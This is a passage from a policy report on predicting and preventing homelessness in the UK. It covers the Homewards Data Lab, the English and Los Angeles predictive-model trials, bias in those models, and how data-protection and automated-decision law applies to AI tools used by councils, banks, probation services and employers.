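| 83,850 | Households councils newly had a duty to help, January to March 2026 | England | Official |
| 4,793 | People sleeping rough on one night in autumn 2025 | England | Official |
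| 382,618 | People recorded as homeless, December 2025 | England | Shelter |
| More than 430,000 | People experiencing homelessness | UK | Homewards |

The household figures come from Homeless Link (2026), the number of children from the housing professional body CIH (2026), and the rough sleeping count from Shelter's *Rough sleeping and child homelessness hit highest levels since records began*. The number of households in temporary accommodation was a record.

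Homewards' figure is larger mainly because it counts people instead of households and covers the whole UK. Reports of the launch did not show how it was calculated, but it is plausible. Subtracting the England total in Shelter's *At least 382,000 people are homeless in England today* (2025) from Homewards' figure leaves about 47,000 people for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Children make up 46% of Shelter's total, close to the half that Homewards reports.

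More than 90% of the people Shelter counted were in temporary accommodation, according to Big Issue. The count misses some hidden homelessness, according to Shelter's *Interactive homelessness map*. The charity Crisis uses another measure, which includes sofa surfing, sleeping in garages and unsuitable temporary accommodation such as B&Bs. Crisis' *A future free from homelessness* estimates that 300,000 households in England are homeless by this measure. A Reuters story published by CP24, *Prince William says his homeless charity has helped thousands* (2026), gave the estimate as 300,000 people in Britain, probably confusing households with people.

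### The case for acting earlier

The official figures support the Lab's basic idea. Of the 83,850 households that councils had to help in early 2026, 44,650, or 53%, were already homeless when the council assessed them. The other 39,200 were at risk of becoming homeless.

Help often works for people who get it in time. When councils ended their prevention work, 55% of the households they had tried to help had housing secured for at least six months, and 25% had become homeless. Some of the 55% would probably have kept or found a home without the council. Even so, reaching people a few weeks earlier would give caseworkers more time to negotiate with a landlord or sort out a benefit claim.

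Banks, energy suppliers and phone companies may notice a person's money problems before a council does. Bringing them together with charities is a sensible use of the prince's influence. Short projects are a cheap way to find out which ideas are worth pursuing.

### Housing, privacy and business interests

Prince William called homelessness "entirely preventable" and "predictable". Homewards bases this on its finding that many people show clear warning signs long before they lose their homes. But Homewards reached that finding by looking back at people who had become homeless. The finding doesn't show how many people with the same signs kept their homes, and predicting homelessness requires telling the two groups apart.

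Predicting who will become homeless also doesn't provide homes. Crisis responded to the August figures by calling for secure, permanent homes and for the government to unfreeze housing benefit so that it covers the actual cost of renting. IPPR (2026), a think tank, also called for a housing-led response. Neither was criticising the Lab, but their argument applies to it. If Carys's rent is permanently more than she can afford, the council will only learn sooner from an early phone call that she needs a cheaper flat, and one may not be available.

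Many households already have a suitable home and need help to keep it. If Carys's hours are cut for only two months, a payment plan could be enough, and the council would not have to find her another home. Homewards has also built affordable homes in some locations, and it works with Lloyds Banking Group to help people secure funding for accommodation and with employers such as Ikea to help them find jobs. The Lab can therefore complement additional housing but can't replace it, and its projects are most likely to help people with a temporary problem.

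Dan Hughes, a trustee of the Lab's partner LandAid, raised concerns about privacy. He said that "a lot of it is about individuals and people" and called for best practice on personal data, according to Malay Mail's *Prince William wants AI to spot homelessness in the UK* (2026). The report also suggested that organisations might share information about people's finances, benefits and health. Good security would not be enough if people hid problems from their bank or doctor for fear that the council would find out. The Lab could avoid much of this risk by starting with area maps and messages that people can ignore.

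Companies may also gain from the Lab. Salesforce contributes its expertise, and successful AI agents would be good publicity for products it sells. Charities needn't refuse the help because of this, since they already use its software and could benefit quickly. But Salesforce's interest is a good reason for someone else to evaluate the agents and for charities to make sure they could move their records to another supplier.

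### What has happened since the launch

The Royal Foundation said on 10 June that the Lab would now focus on delivery. The foundation's news page listed nothing about the Lab between the launch and 10 September. As of early December, the Lab does not appear to have published any results, or even a list of its projects and their locations. Companies and councils may be working on projects without announcing them, but nobody outside the Lab can tell how far they have got.

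Homewards has reported that in its first three years it supported more than 2,400 people before they became homeless, placed 70 individuals and families in stable homes and helped more than 250 people into work (Big Issue, *Homewards*, 2026). Those results run to June 2026, so the Lab can have contributed little or nothing to them.

The 2,400 people amount to about 130 per location each year. Some would have kept their homes without Homewards, and the programme has not given an estimate of how many. The Lab's projects, like BridgeAI's grants, will need a comparison group to show their effect.

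On 27 November ministers announced that more than 3,000 people sleeping rough had been offered a route off the streets, a month after new funding reached local areas. MHCLG's *Thousands sleeping rough offered a route off the streets* (2026) attributes this to government funding, so the Lab should not get credit for this work.

Homewards is due to end in June 2028, five years after it began. Unless the Royal Foundation extends the programme, the Lab has about 18 months left to choose and run projects and find out whether they helped anyone keep their home.

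## Earlier trials of predicting homelessness from records

News reports of the Data Lab's launch, such as Channels Television's *UK Homelessness ‘Preventable’ With AI Says, Prince Williams* (2026), presented homelessness as preventable with AI. This combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that records can identify who is likely to lose their home, and the second is that contacting those people changes what happens to them.

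The evidence that records can predict homelessness is better than the evidence that early contact prevents it. Randomised trials in England and Los Angeles are testing whether early contact keeps people housed, but neither appears to have published results by early December 2026.

### Building a model from council records

Councils already hold much of the information a predictive model needs. *Homelessness and rough sleeping* (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2024) lists data for the ministry's trial, including rent arrears, council tax arrears, overpaid housing benefit, Universal Credit data, social care records and past homelessness cases.

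Arundel (2025), in *Can we predict and prevent homelessness?*, outlines how software turns such records into a risk score. Developers usually work in this order:

1. They choose a past date, such as 1 January 2024, and collect what the council knew about each household on that day.
2. They add the outcome, which is whether the household became homeless in the following months.
3. The software looks for combinations of records that were more common among households that became homeless. Rent arrears alone may mean little, but rent arrears with council tax debt and a recent cut in benefits may mean a lot.
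4. The developers test the model on households it did not learn from, preferably from a later period, and compare its scores with what happened.
5. The council runs the model on current records, and its staff contact the households with the highest scores.

Arundel cites a Los Angeles study whose model needed about 50 pieces of information for acceptable results and 150 to 200 for the best ones. Many English councils could not supply that much. Arundel suggests they might use simple if-then rules instead, such as flagging every household that is behind on both rent and council tax. Staff could also explain such a rule to the people they phone.

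Step 2 has a weakness that more data would not fix. Councils mostly find out that someone is homeless when that person asks them for help. A person who sleeps on friends' sofas and never contacts the council may appear in the records as someone who kept their home, and the model will then be trained to rate similar people as low risk.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose an area has 100,000 households, of which 1,000 will become homeless. A model correctly flags 80% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 99,000.

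| | Will become homeless | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,900 | 10,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 89,100 | 89,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 10,700 households the model flags, only 800, about 7%, would have become homeless. The other 9,900 are false positives. The share is low because homelessness is rare, not because the model is especially bad. So many more households keep their homes than lose them that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false positives than correct flags.

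Statisticians call the 80% the model's sensitivity, the 10% its false positive rate and the 7% its precision. Its overall accuracy, the share of all households it classifies correctly, is about 90%. A model that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate but useless, so a council buying such a system should ask the supplier for the model's sensitivity and precision.

A precision of 7% can still be useful, because flagged households are more than seven times as likely to be at risk as households in the area as a whole. The council could also raise the score at which it flags a household. If the higher threshold caught 40% of the households at risk and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would produce 400 correct flags and 990 false positives. About 29% of flagged households would then be at risk, but the model would miss 600 at-risk households instead of 200.

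### A £10 phone call and a £5,000 package

The right setting depends on what help the council offers. Suppose a phone call costs £10 and prevents homelessness for one in ten of the households truly at risk, while a £5,000 package of money and support prevents it for half of them.

| Offer | Households flagged | Total cost | Cases prevented | Cost per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call, original setting | 10,700 | £107,000 | 80 | About £1,340 |
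| £5,000 package, original setting | 10,700 | £53.5 million | 400 | About £134,000 |
| £5,000 package, stricter setting | 1,390 | £6.95 million | 200 | About £35,000 |

The *Analytical annex*, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's evidence paper for the National Plan to End Homelessness, estimates that one person sleeping rough costs public services between £13,010 and £43,500 a year. Other kinds of homelessness cost different amounts, so this is only a rough guide. On these figures, the call would probably be good value even if nine in ten people at risk got nothing from it. The package would be hard to justify for everyone on the longer list, but might be worth it for those on the shorter one.

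A council could also combine the two by phoning all 10,700 households to ask about their situation and reserving the £5,000 for those who turned out to need it. The calls would correct many of the model's mistakes, but for each false positive, someone would still have examined a household's records without good reason.

Southwark Council in London is testing an even cheaper offer, in a trial of about 9,000 households. It will identify residents who might need advice and offer half of them, chosen at random, an AI chatbot called Housing Helper. According to the Centre for Homelessness Impact's *AI chatbot to offer housing advice*, the chatbot uses guidance from the government, Shelter and Citizens Advice, and can assess someone's situation and draft letters to a landlord in more than 100 languages. Residents who don't need it can ignore the offer, so false positives do little harm. But wrong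 advice could lead to someone losing their home, so the trial should check whether the chatbot's answers are correct as well as how many people use it. Results are due in spring 2027.

### The housing ministry's trial

The ministry's own trial, Using Data to Prevent Homelessness, tests phone calls from council staff. The Centre for Homelessness Impact, a charity that studies which policies reduce homelessness, manages the trial. Xantura, a technology company, supplies the predictive model, and the research firm Verian evaluates the trial with the consultancy Simetrica-Jacobs.

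The four participating councils are Barking and Dagenham and Newham in London, Stockport in Greater Manchester, and Test Valley in Hampshire. The ministry's November 2024 notice also listed Kensington and Chelsea, but later accounts omit it. The mix is deliberate, because the warning signs in a London borough may differ from those in rural Hampshire.

The Centre for Homelessness Impact's *How a predictive model can help end homelessness* (2025) describes the trial's design. Each council's system replaces names, addresses and other identifying details with pseudonyms before sending the records to Xantura. The model lists about 500 people in each area who are at risk of becoming homeless within nine months. Verian splits each list at random into two equal groups and returns one to the council, whose system restores the names.

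Council staff phone the people in that group and offer help, such as rescheduling their debts. Nobody phones the others during the trial, but they can still ask the council for its usual support. This is fair as long as nobody knows whether the calls work, and councils could not phone every household at risk anyway.

The trial can measure how often the model is right by counting how many of the flagged households that get no early call become homeless. It can also test whether the calls help by comparing those households with the ones that get a call.

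The trial may be too small to detect a modest benefit. It has about 2,000 households, roughly 1,000 in each group. If 7% of the group without calls became homeless, as in the example above, that would be 70 households. If calls prevented a quarter of these cases, the other group would have about 52, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The trial is more likely to detect a benefit if the people at the top of Xantura's list face a much higher risk than 7%. By comparison, researchers planning *A National Study of Targeted Homelessness Prevention* in the United States want 20,000 to 30,000 participants.

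The results are late. In March 2025, the Centre for Homelessness Impact's *Using data to prevent homelessness* gave autumn 2025 as the expected date, but a month later Arundel promised results in 2026. The Centre's page for the wider programme, *Test and Learn and Systems-Wide Evaluation*, listed interim findings as expected from early 2026. Arundel and Whelan's *Building Capacity for AI and Evaluation in Homelessness Prevention* offers early lessons about running the trial, including how to negotiate data-sharing agreements, but does not report whether fewer people became homeless.

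### Barking and Dagenham, and a bold claim from Maidstone

Before the trial, Barking and Dagenham had taken a similar approach to council tax arrears, using its records to find residents who were behind and phoning them to offer support. Those it called were more likely to agree a payment plan than similar residents it had not called.

This shows that people will respond to an unexpected call from the council, but not that the calls kept anyone housed. A payment plan also gets the council its money back, so counting plans is a poor substitute for counting how many people lost their homes.

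For the ministry's trial, the borough gave the job to "community navigators", officers trained to talk to residents about their whole situation instead of a single debt. Sarah Merriam, who leads the project there, said residents were not used to the council working this way but had received earlier outreach "really positively". She expected most of the people on the list to be in financial difficulty, and others to be young people who had recently left care or residents living alone with little family support. A payment plan might help someone in debt, but an isolated 19-year-old would need different help. The score doesn't show which problem a resident has, so the navigators have to find out.

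The most dramatic reported result comes from Maidstone in Kent, where Xantura's *Reducing Homelessness in Maidstone Case Study* credits the company's risk alerts with a 40% reduction in homelessness. Arundel reports more cautiously that households Maidstone contacted were less likely to become homeless. Xantura sells the system, and neither result comes from a randomised trial. People who answer the phone and accept help may be better organised, or in less trouble, than those who do not.

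### Los Angeles County's prevention programme

The largest body of evidence comes from Los Angeles County, whose Homelessness Prevention Unit offers much more expensive help. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built its predictive model from anonymised county records. LAist, a local news outlet, reports that these include emergency room visits, psychiatric admissions, food assistance and arrests.

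County staff match the people on the model's list to their names and contact details, check that they are still eligible, and then select half at random. Smart Cities Dive reports that the unit sends letters and makes three calls over three weeks to every phone number it can find.

People who enrol work with a case manager for four to six months and receive an average of $6,469, which they can spend on rent, food, debts, transport or furniture. The programme costs a little over $12,000 per household, including administration, and serves about 700 people a year. To test how much money people need, the unit randomly assigns single people either $4,000 or $6,000, with larger sums for families, according to County News.

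Janey Rountree, who runs the California Policy Lab, told LAist that the people the model identifies have about a one-in-four chance of becoming homeless within 18 months. That is far higher than the 7% in the example, though most people on the list would still keep their homes without help.

Rountree also said that 90% of people completed the programme and were still housed. But if only one in four would have become homeless over 18 months, most would still have been housed after six months without the programme.

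*Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test. The researchers followed 1,620 people whom the unit tried to contact in 2022 and early 2023. Only 335 (21%) enrolled, and the others were unreachable, ineligible or unwilling. The researchers compared those who enrolled with those who did not over 18 months, adjusting for characteristics such as age, health and past homelessness.

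| Outcome within 18 months | Enrolled | Not enrolled (adjusted) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any record of homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9% | No |
| Used a shelter or street outreach | 1.8% | 6.2% | Yes |
| Mental health crisis care | 5.4% | 9.4% | Yes |
| Arrest leading to a jail booking | 8.1% | 13.9% | Yes |
| Emergency or inpatient hospital visit | 15.2% | 16.6% | No |

The report's headline result is 71% lower use of shelters and street outreach, which means about 6 of the 335 people used them, compared with an expected 21. The first row matters more, because any record of homelessness is the main outcome for both the model and the randomised trial. The difference in that row was only 4.3 percentage points and could be due to chance.

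If the programme did cause that difference, it would prevent one case for every 23 households enrolled, at about $280,000 per case prevented. The true figure could be much better or worse, since the sample was small and the unit has since changed how it works. But the calculation shows why a costly programme has to change outcomes for a large share of the people it reaches.

Blackwell and colleagues warn that enrolment may not have caused any of the improvements. For example, county records would not show whether someone was already facing eviction when the unit called. The enrolled group also had fewer arrests and mental health crises before the programme began, which could explain much of the later difference.

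The county has been running a randomised trial since February 2023. It contacts one group and leaves a control group alone. County News expected results in 2026, but the California Policy Lab now expects them in 2027.

A low enrolment rate would also limit how many households English councils could help. If only 21% of the 800 correctly flagged households in the example accepted help, the council would reach about 170 of the original 1,000. Los Angeles later raised its enrolment rate by 67% by changing how staff contacted and enrolled people. A better model alone could not have achieved this, because the people were already on the list.

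Cost of Living, a website on economics and health, reports that modest cash payments in a randomised Canadian trial significantly reduced the number of days participants spent homeless. The participants were already homeless, so the researchers could see who needed the money. The result does not show that a council could choose the right people months in advance.

### Bias and missing people

The records a model uses do not cover everyone equally. People from ethnic minorities are over-represented among households that English councils have a duty to help, according to the ministry's annex. A model trained on those cases may give people from these groups higher scores. In Los Angeles, where the records include arrests, heavier policing of a neighbourhood could also raise its residents' scores.

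Xantura's model for the English trial leaves out protected characteristics, such as ethnicity and disability. This is a reasonable precaution, but an address or a type of benefit can stand in for these characteristics because it may be closely linked to them. Verian does receive data on ethnicity, disability and other characteristics for the evaluation, so it can check whether the help works equally well for different groups. It should also publish how often the model was wrong for each group.

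Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that a flag leads to an offer of help, not a punishment. An extra phone call does much less harm than an extra police visit. The worse bias is then usually one that misses people who need help.

Someone who has never claimed a benefit, owed council tax or used social care may barely appear in the council's records. If Carys, the tenant in the previous section's example, rents from a private landlord, the council's rent records won't show her missed rent. Los Angeles has a similar gap because its programme serves only people who have recently used county services. The banks in the Data Lab could fill some of these gaps.

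The California Policy Lab's *New Report Offers In-Depth View of LA County’s Groundbreaking AI-Powered Homelessness Prevention* therefore says the programme should complement the existing prevention services that people seek out for themselves, not replace them. This is sensible, because a council that closed its advice desk to pay for a model would no longer reach many of the people missing from its data.

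### Mistrust among residents and councils

Residents have reason to be suspicious of an unexpected call from a council, especially if they owe it money. According to Arundel, people are wary of algorithms that lead to sanctions but more positive about those that lead to support. That distinction is convincing only if the council keeps support separate from sanctions. Barking and Dagenham's calls about council tax mixed help with debt recovery, even if the officers were kind. A council could reassure people by promising not to use its list of residents at risk of homelessness to collect debts or investigate benefit claims.

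A defender of the Los Angeles programme told StateScoop, a news site about American state government, that predictive analytics at its worst could "inflict harm on communities". She argued that the risk was worth taking to find people who would not otherwise connect with services. Her argument is strongest for people with severe mental illness, who are more common in this programme than in the county's conventional prevention schemes. It would be weaker for people who would have asked for help themselves a few weeks later.

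Councils can be as reluctant as residents. *Barriers to data sharing between DLUHC and local councils* (2023), a study for the housing ministry, then called the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities (DLUHC), describes interviews with staff from 11 councils about sharing personal data with central government. Seven of the interviewees worked for councils that had previously refused to sign agreements to share homelessness data.

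Some councils feared making a legal mistake, and smaller ones lacked the staff and money to prepare the data. Others worried that central government would use the data for border enforcement or benefit claims, or that sharing it would affect their funding. Many could not see what they would get in return for sharing it.

The sample was small and the councils volunteered, so the study cannot show how common each concern is. It also concerned sending data to the ministry, whereas a local model can keep names inside the council. But legal worries and a lack of staff would affect local projects too.

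The paper recommended that the ministry take more responsibility for the legal agreements, explain how it would use the data and report the results back to councils. Reporting back is probably the best of these ideas, because a housing manager is more likely to spend a week cleaning records if the council gets a list of residents it could help.

### What the National Plan commits to

In December 2025 the government published Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *A National Plan to End Homelessness* (2025), which applies to England. On data and evidence, ministers promised to:

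- work with councils to identify what data they need on who becomes homeless, why, and what support would help
- shorten the time between collecting data and publishing it, and look for ways to reduce the work for councils
- publish dashboards that let anyone compare councils' performance
- send ministry advisers to help councils use data to identify people earlier
- fill gaps in the evidence, including on early prevention
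- continue testing new approaches, and help councils adopt those with clear benefits.

Most of these commitments concern statistics about areas and services, not predictions about individuals. Dashboards could show that one council prevents more homelessness than its neighbour, but they would not identify the people either council should contact. Ministers set no funding amount or deadline for any of the six. The promise to reduce councils' work addresses one of the barriers from 2023, but none of the commitments deals directly with the fear of making a legal mistake.

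The government promised only to "explore opportunities" to use AI responsibly. Its early work was on temporary accommodation, which helps people who have already lost their homes.

In the plan, the government cites the trial with Xantura as an example of the testing and credits it with helping councils "combine and use data". That is progress, but it doesn't show that the trial helped anyone keep their home. The government did not promise to introduce predictive models nationally, and it was right to wait. Ministers have committed to helping councils use the approach if the trial shows a clear benefit. If it finds no effect, councils will need to know whether the model identified the wrong people or the phone calls did too little, so the ministry should publish results for both the model and the calls.

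## The legal duties that apply to each measure

The UK has no general law on AI, so the tools in all three measures come under older laws that apply to any technology. Data protection law covers every organisation that handles information about identifiable people. Other duties depend on who uses the tool.

| Rule | Government department | Council | Charity or private firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Binding | Binding | Binding |
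| Ban on discrimination | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Public sector equality duty | Binding | Binding | Binding only for public functions |
| Human Rights Act | Binding | Binding | Binding only for public functions |
| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Required by government policy, not by law | Encouraged | Does not apply |
| AI Playbook | Guidance | Guidance | Does not apply |

A charity carries out a public function if, for example, a council pays it to assess homeless people on the council's behalf. Northern Ireland, one of the Data Lab's six locations, has its own equality laws.

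### Who is responsible for the data

Most data protection duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data only on the controller's instructions. In the English trial of phone calls to households at risk of homelessness, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government is the controller, while Xantura and Verian process data for it.

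A controller needs a lawful basis for using personal data, which is one of a fixed list of legal grounds. The ministry relies on its work as a public body, so it does not need residents' consent. Its privacy notice confusingly includes the phrase "If you allow us to use your personal data", although residents can ask to withdraw. Private firms more often rely on a contract with the person, or on legitimate interests, which they must weigh against the person's interests.

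Using information about health, ethnicity, sexuality or criminal records needs a further justification. The trial uses data on mental health, substance misuse and youth offending. The ministry justifies its use of the health data on the ground of "substantial public interest", which a bank or employer would find harder to rely on.

Police, prisons and probation follow a separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018 when they investigate crimes or carry out sentences. That part gives people fewer rights, with no general right to object to the use of their data.

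Large-scale use of health or criminal records normally counts as high-risk, so the controller must complete a data protection impact assessment first. If the assessment finds a high risk that the controller cannot reduce, the controller must consult the regulator before starting. The controller does not have to publish the assessment.

The Information Commission took over from the ICO as the UK's data protection regulator on 30 September 2026, with the same powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

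### Automated decisions since February 2026

UK law used to ban organisations from letting software make decisions about people, with narrow exceptions. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed most of these decisions with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The change does not apply to decisions made before that date.

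The rules cover a decision only if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and no human was meaningfully involved. The controller must then:

- tell the person about the decision
- let them comment on it
- let them ask for a human to intervene
- let them contest it.

Stricter limits remain for health and other sensitive data. Decisions using such data can be fully automated only with the person's explicit consent, or where a law or contract makes the decision necessary and there is also a substantial public interest. These limits do not cover criminal records, which do not count as sensitive data for this purpose.

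The law enforcement version covers only decisions with an adverse effect. It also lets a controller withhold the four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a human reconsiders the decision as soon as possible.

Much therefore depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The Act does not define it, but does require organisations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. In its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO promised a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The law firm Stevens & Bolton interprets the draft to mean that the reviewer must understand the system and have real authority to override it. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes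 effect.

By these tests, a listing officer would be involved if they looked at the case, considered another date and sometimes chose it, but hardly involved if they approved 60 of J-AI's suggestions in ten minutes. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in councils, warns that public bodies may owe people human review and an explanation even when a decision falls outside these rules.

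The ICO acknowledged in its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that organisations have not applied the test consistently. They are still waiting for final guidance, which the regulator called "forthcoming" on 13 November in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising. To help it write the code, the ICO was also collecting evidence until 20 November on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

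In its privacy notice, the housing ministry promises not to use the data for "any automated decision making". This is legally true, because an offer of help by phone is unlikely to count as a significant effect, but it is misleading in the ordinary sense, since software picks the 500 people on each council's list and a random draw decides who gets a call.

### Equality, transparency and the AI Playbook

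The public sector equality duty requires public bodies to consider how their work affects people of different races, sexes, ages and other protected groups. They must do this before they act and continue to do so afterwards, but the duty doesn't guarantee equal results. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in the Bridges case that South Wales Police could not simply rely on its supplier, and had broken the duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased.

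Given the ruling, a court might find that the MoJ has not met its duty if it has not checked whether Justice Transcribe makes more mistakes with some accents. A probation officer's review of each summary would not replace that check, because one officer cannot see a pattern across 1.5 million meetings.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is weaker because nobody can sue a department for ignoring it. The government announced in February 2024 that all central departments would have to use it. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows departments to withhold some details, such as those that would harm law enforcement or commercial interests.

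The Ministry of Justice has published a record for one prison tool, which scores staff notes of their sessions with prisoners. The record includes a contact address, the names of the techniques used and an admission that the old monthly scores "aren't statistically valid". A similar record for Justice Transcribe would be more useful to someone on probation than the ministry's published usage figures, which do not show who is responsible for the tool or how it works.

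Other tools besides Justice Transcribe also lacked records. In September the Ministry of Justice listed records for eight tools as "pending", including Fred, a chatbot for people on probation, and the criminal court listing pilots, which are very probably J-AI. The ministry does not appear to have published an impact assessment for Justice Transcribe or J-AI. It almost certainly needed one for Justice Transcribe, which handles health and criminal information about a large number of people, and probably needed one for J-AI.

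J-AI would help with listing, which is a judicial function. The Information Commission cannot supervise courts acting in a judicial capacity, and the equality duty does not cover judicial functions, so neither safeguard would apply to a judge's choice of date. Both should still apply to the officials who build and test the software, which makes checks before launch more important.

The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for officials, including using AI lawfully, keeping meaningful human control at the right stages and being open about its use. Following them would make many of a department's legal duties easier to meet, but the Playbook creates no rights for the public. The same is true of the MoJ's own ethics framework, for which *Principles to Practice* (2025) describes a toolkit for staff.

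### A mistake in a probation summary

The law enforcement rules are the main protection for the man on licence whose summary wrongly says he has visited his former partner's street. The MoJ is the controller, because HM Prison and Probation Service is part of it. It does not need his consent to record the meeting, and his consent would mean little because he could be sent back to prison.

The ministry must keep the record accurate and, as far as possible, separate facts from personal assessments. A good summary would distinguish "he said he had not been there" from "he seemed evasive". The officer has to check the text, and whoever considers a recall to prison should look at the evidence behind the summary. A summary by itself is not a decision, so the four safeguards for automated decisions don't apply as long as a person genuinely decides on the recall.

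He could ask for a copy of his record, although the ministry can withhold parts of it, for example to protect someone else. If the record is wrong, he can ask for a correction, but the ministry may have to keep the original as evidence and restrict its use instead. If he is recalled, he has a right to know the reasons and to respond, but by then he is already in prison.

His former partner is in a worse position if the summary leaves out a threat against her. She has no right to read his record, and might learn of the omission only if he attacked her and officials reviewed the case.

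### A bank that notices missed rent

If the bank's software flags the account of Carys, the Newport tenant whose rent payment failed, and shows her a link to advice, the bank is the only data controller. It could probably rely on legitimate interests as its lawful basis, but it should explain this use in its privacy notice and complete an impact assessment. Carys can object to this use of her data. Her payments could also reveal sensitive information, such as regular visits to a private clinic, so the bank would be safer using only the record of the missed rent payment.

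Passing her name to Newport council is much harder to justify. The bank also owes her a duty of confidentiality, so asking her first would be safest. The council would become a controller for the data it received, and could rely on its public duties to prevent homelessness to justify using it. It would also have to consider equality before adopting the scheme. Homewards would share responsibility if it helped decide how the project used named customers' data, but not if it only introduced the bank to the council.

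The 2025 Act added a lawful basis for safeguarding vulnerable people. It probably wouldn't cover Carys, because an adult qualifies only if their care needs leave them unable to protect themselves. Her son might qualify as a child, but the bank would have to show that sharing the data was necessary to protect him. The Act also bars organisations from relying on this basis when software alone makes a significant decision.

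Offering Carys advice is unlikely to be a significant decision, but freezing her account or cutting her overdraft could be. A customer with savings elsewhere might barely notice a frozen account, while Carys could miss another rent payment. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO's draft guidance uses a frozen account as an example of a decision that affects some people much more than others, and encourages organisations to give everyone the safeguards unless they can reliably tell who would be more affected.

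Carys could find out about the flag by asking the bank for her data, but something would have to prompt her to ask. She could at least tell from the link in the app that the bank had noticed something. A secret flag that only lowered her credit limit would be harder to discover.

### A hiring tool with a BridgeAI grant

Some BridgeAI projects use little personal data. MapMortar's software, for example, classifies building facades, so most of these rules hardly affect it. They would affect a tool for sorting job applications much more.

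Suppose a food manufacturer uses a grant to test such a tool. It receives 400 applications, the software rejects 300, and a manager reads the other 100. The manager plays no part in the 300 rejections, so they are automated decisions, and they have a significant effect because the applicants lose the chance of a job. The manufacturer has to tell those applicants about the automated decision and let them ask a person to review it. If applications mention a disability or illness, the manufacturer would probably have to put a person in charge of the rejections, because it would struggle to meet the stricter rules for health data.

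The manufacturer is the controller, and the AI company is its processor. If the AI company also used the applications to train its own products, it would become a controller for that use. Paying part of the cost does not by itself make Innovate UK responsible for the applicants' data. In October the regulator warned companies that they remain responsible for personal data even when AI acts autonomously (Hodge, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, 2026).

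The manufacturer would also be liable if the tool put older or disabled applicants at an unjustified disadvantage, even if it bought the software in good faith. It therefore needs to test the tool's results for different groups before relying on them.

The ICO found that many employers were making fully automated hiring decisions, probably without realising it. An employer that wrongly believes a person is involved will not tell applicants about their rights, so many would never know they had been rejected by an automated decision.

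### Where to complain

| Case | First complaint | Next step | Court or tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation summary | Probation Service | Prisons and Probation Ombudsman | Parole Board for many recalls, or judicial review |
| Bank's flag | The bank or Newport council | Financial Ombudsman Service for the bank, Public Services Ombudsman for Wales for the council | County court |
| Hiring tool | The employer | Information Commission | Employment tribunal for discrimination, county court for misuse of data |

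People in the first two cases can also take data protection complaints to the Information Commission. Under the 2025 Act, organisations must acknowledge such complaints within 30 days. All of the Act's data protection provisions are now in force, according to the ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*.

However, the regulator might not investigate. In June, campaigners threatened it with legal action, accusing it of ignoring thousands of complaints. Critics called its new way of sorting complaints a "digital bin", according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). A court can award compensation, but suing over one wrong sentence is slow and can cost more than the claim is worth.

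### The case for relying on existing law

Ministers argue that the law already covers AI because it applies to what organisations do, whatever technology they use. Narayan, then a junior technology minister, cited data protection, human rights and equality law in evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In December 2025 he had told MPs that "enforcement and mechanisms for redress will apply" when AI systems break the rules (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

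Lord Harper, a Conservative peer and former minister, opposes a single AI regulator. In a June debate he argued that existing regulators should apply common principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This has practical advantages, since the Financial Conduct Authority already understands banks and a new body would need years to learn about banking, probation and recruitment.

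The three cases partly support this view. The man on licence, Carys and the job applicants all have legal rights today, and Parliament does not need to mention AI for those rights to apply.

### The case for an AI law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights reached the opposite conclusion in September, after an inquiry lasting more than a year. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the law "patchy and confused" and said developers had too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The manufacturer in the example is responsible for a hiring tool it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

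The committee wants a law with stricter duties for riskier systems, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. The law would ban some uses, including software that infers people's emotions, and require approval before anyone sold or used high-risk systems. Both developers and users would have to find and address risks. Organisations would have to tell people when AI significantly affects them and explain the AI's purpose.

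The committee also wants one independent regulator with powers to punish wrongdoing. Its news release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement.

Lord Holmes argues in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) that regulators apply the current principles unevenly and that some uses of AI have no competent regulator at all. The Ada Lovelace Institute also told the committee that some uses have no competent regulator, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*. Computer Weekly reported in February that regulators had said a lack of resources limits their enforcement.

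The committee's case is strongest on disclosure, because Carys and the job applicants cannot use their rights if they don't know that software flagged or rejected them. Duties on developers would also help small firms that buy AI with BridgeAI grants. The case for a single regulator is less clear because an underfunded new body could be as slow as the old ones, though people would find it easier to know where to complain.

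### No AI bill by December 2026

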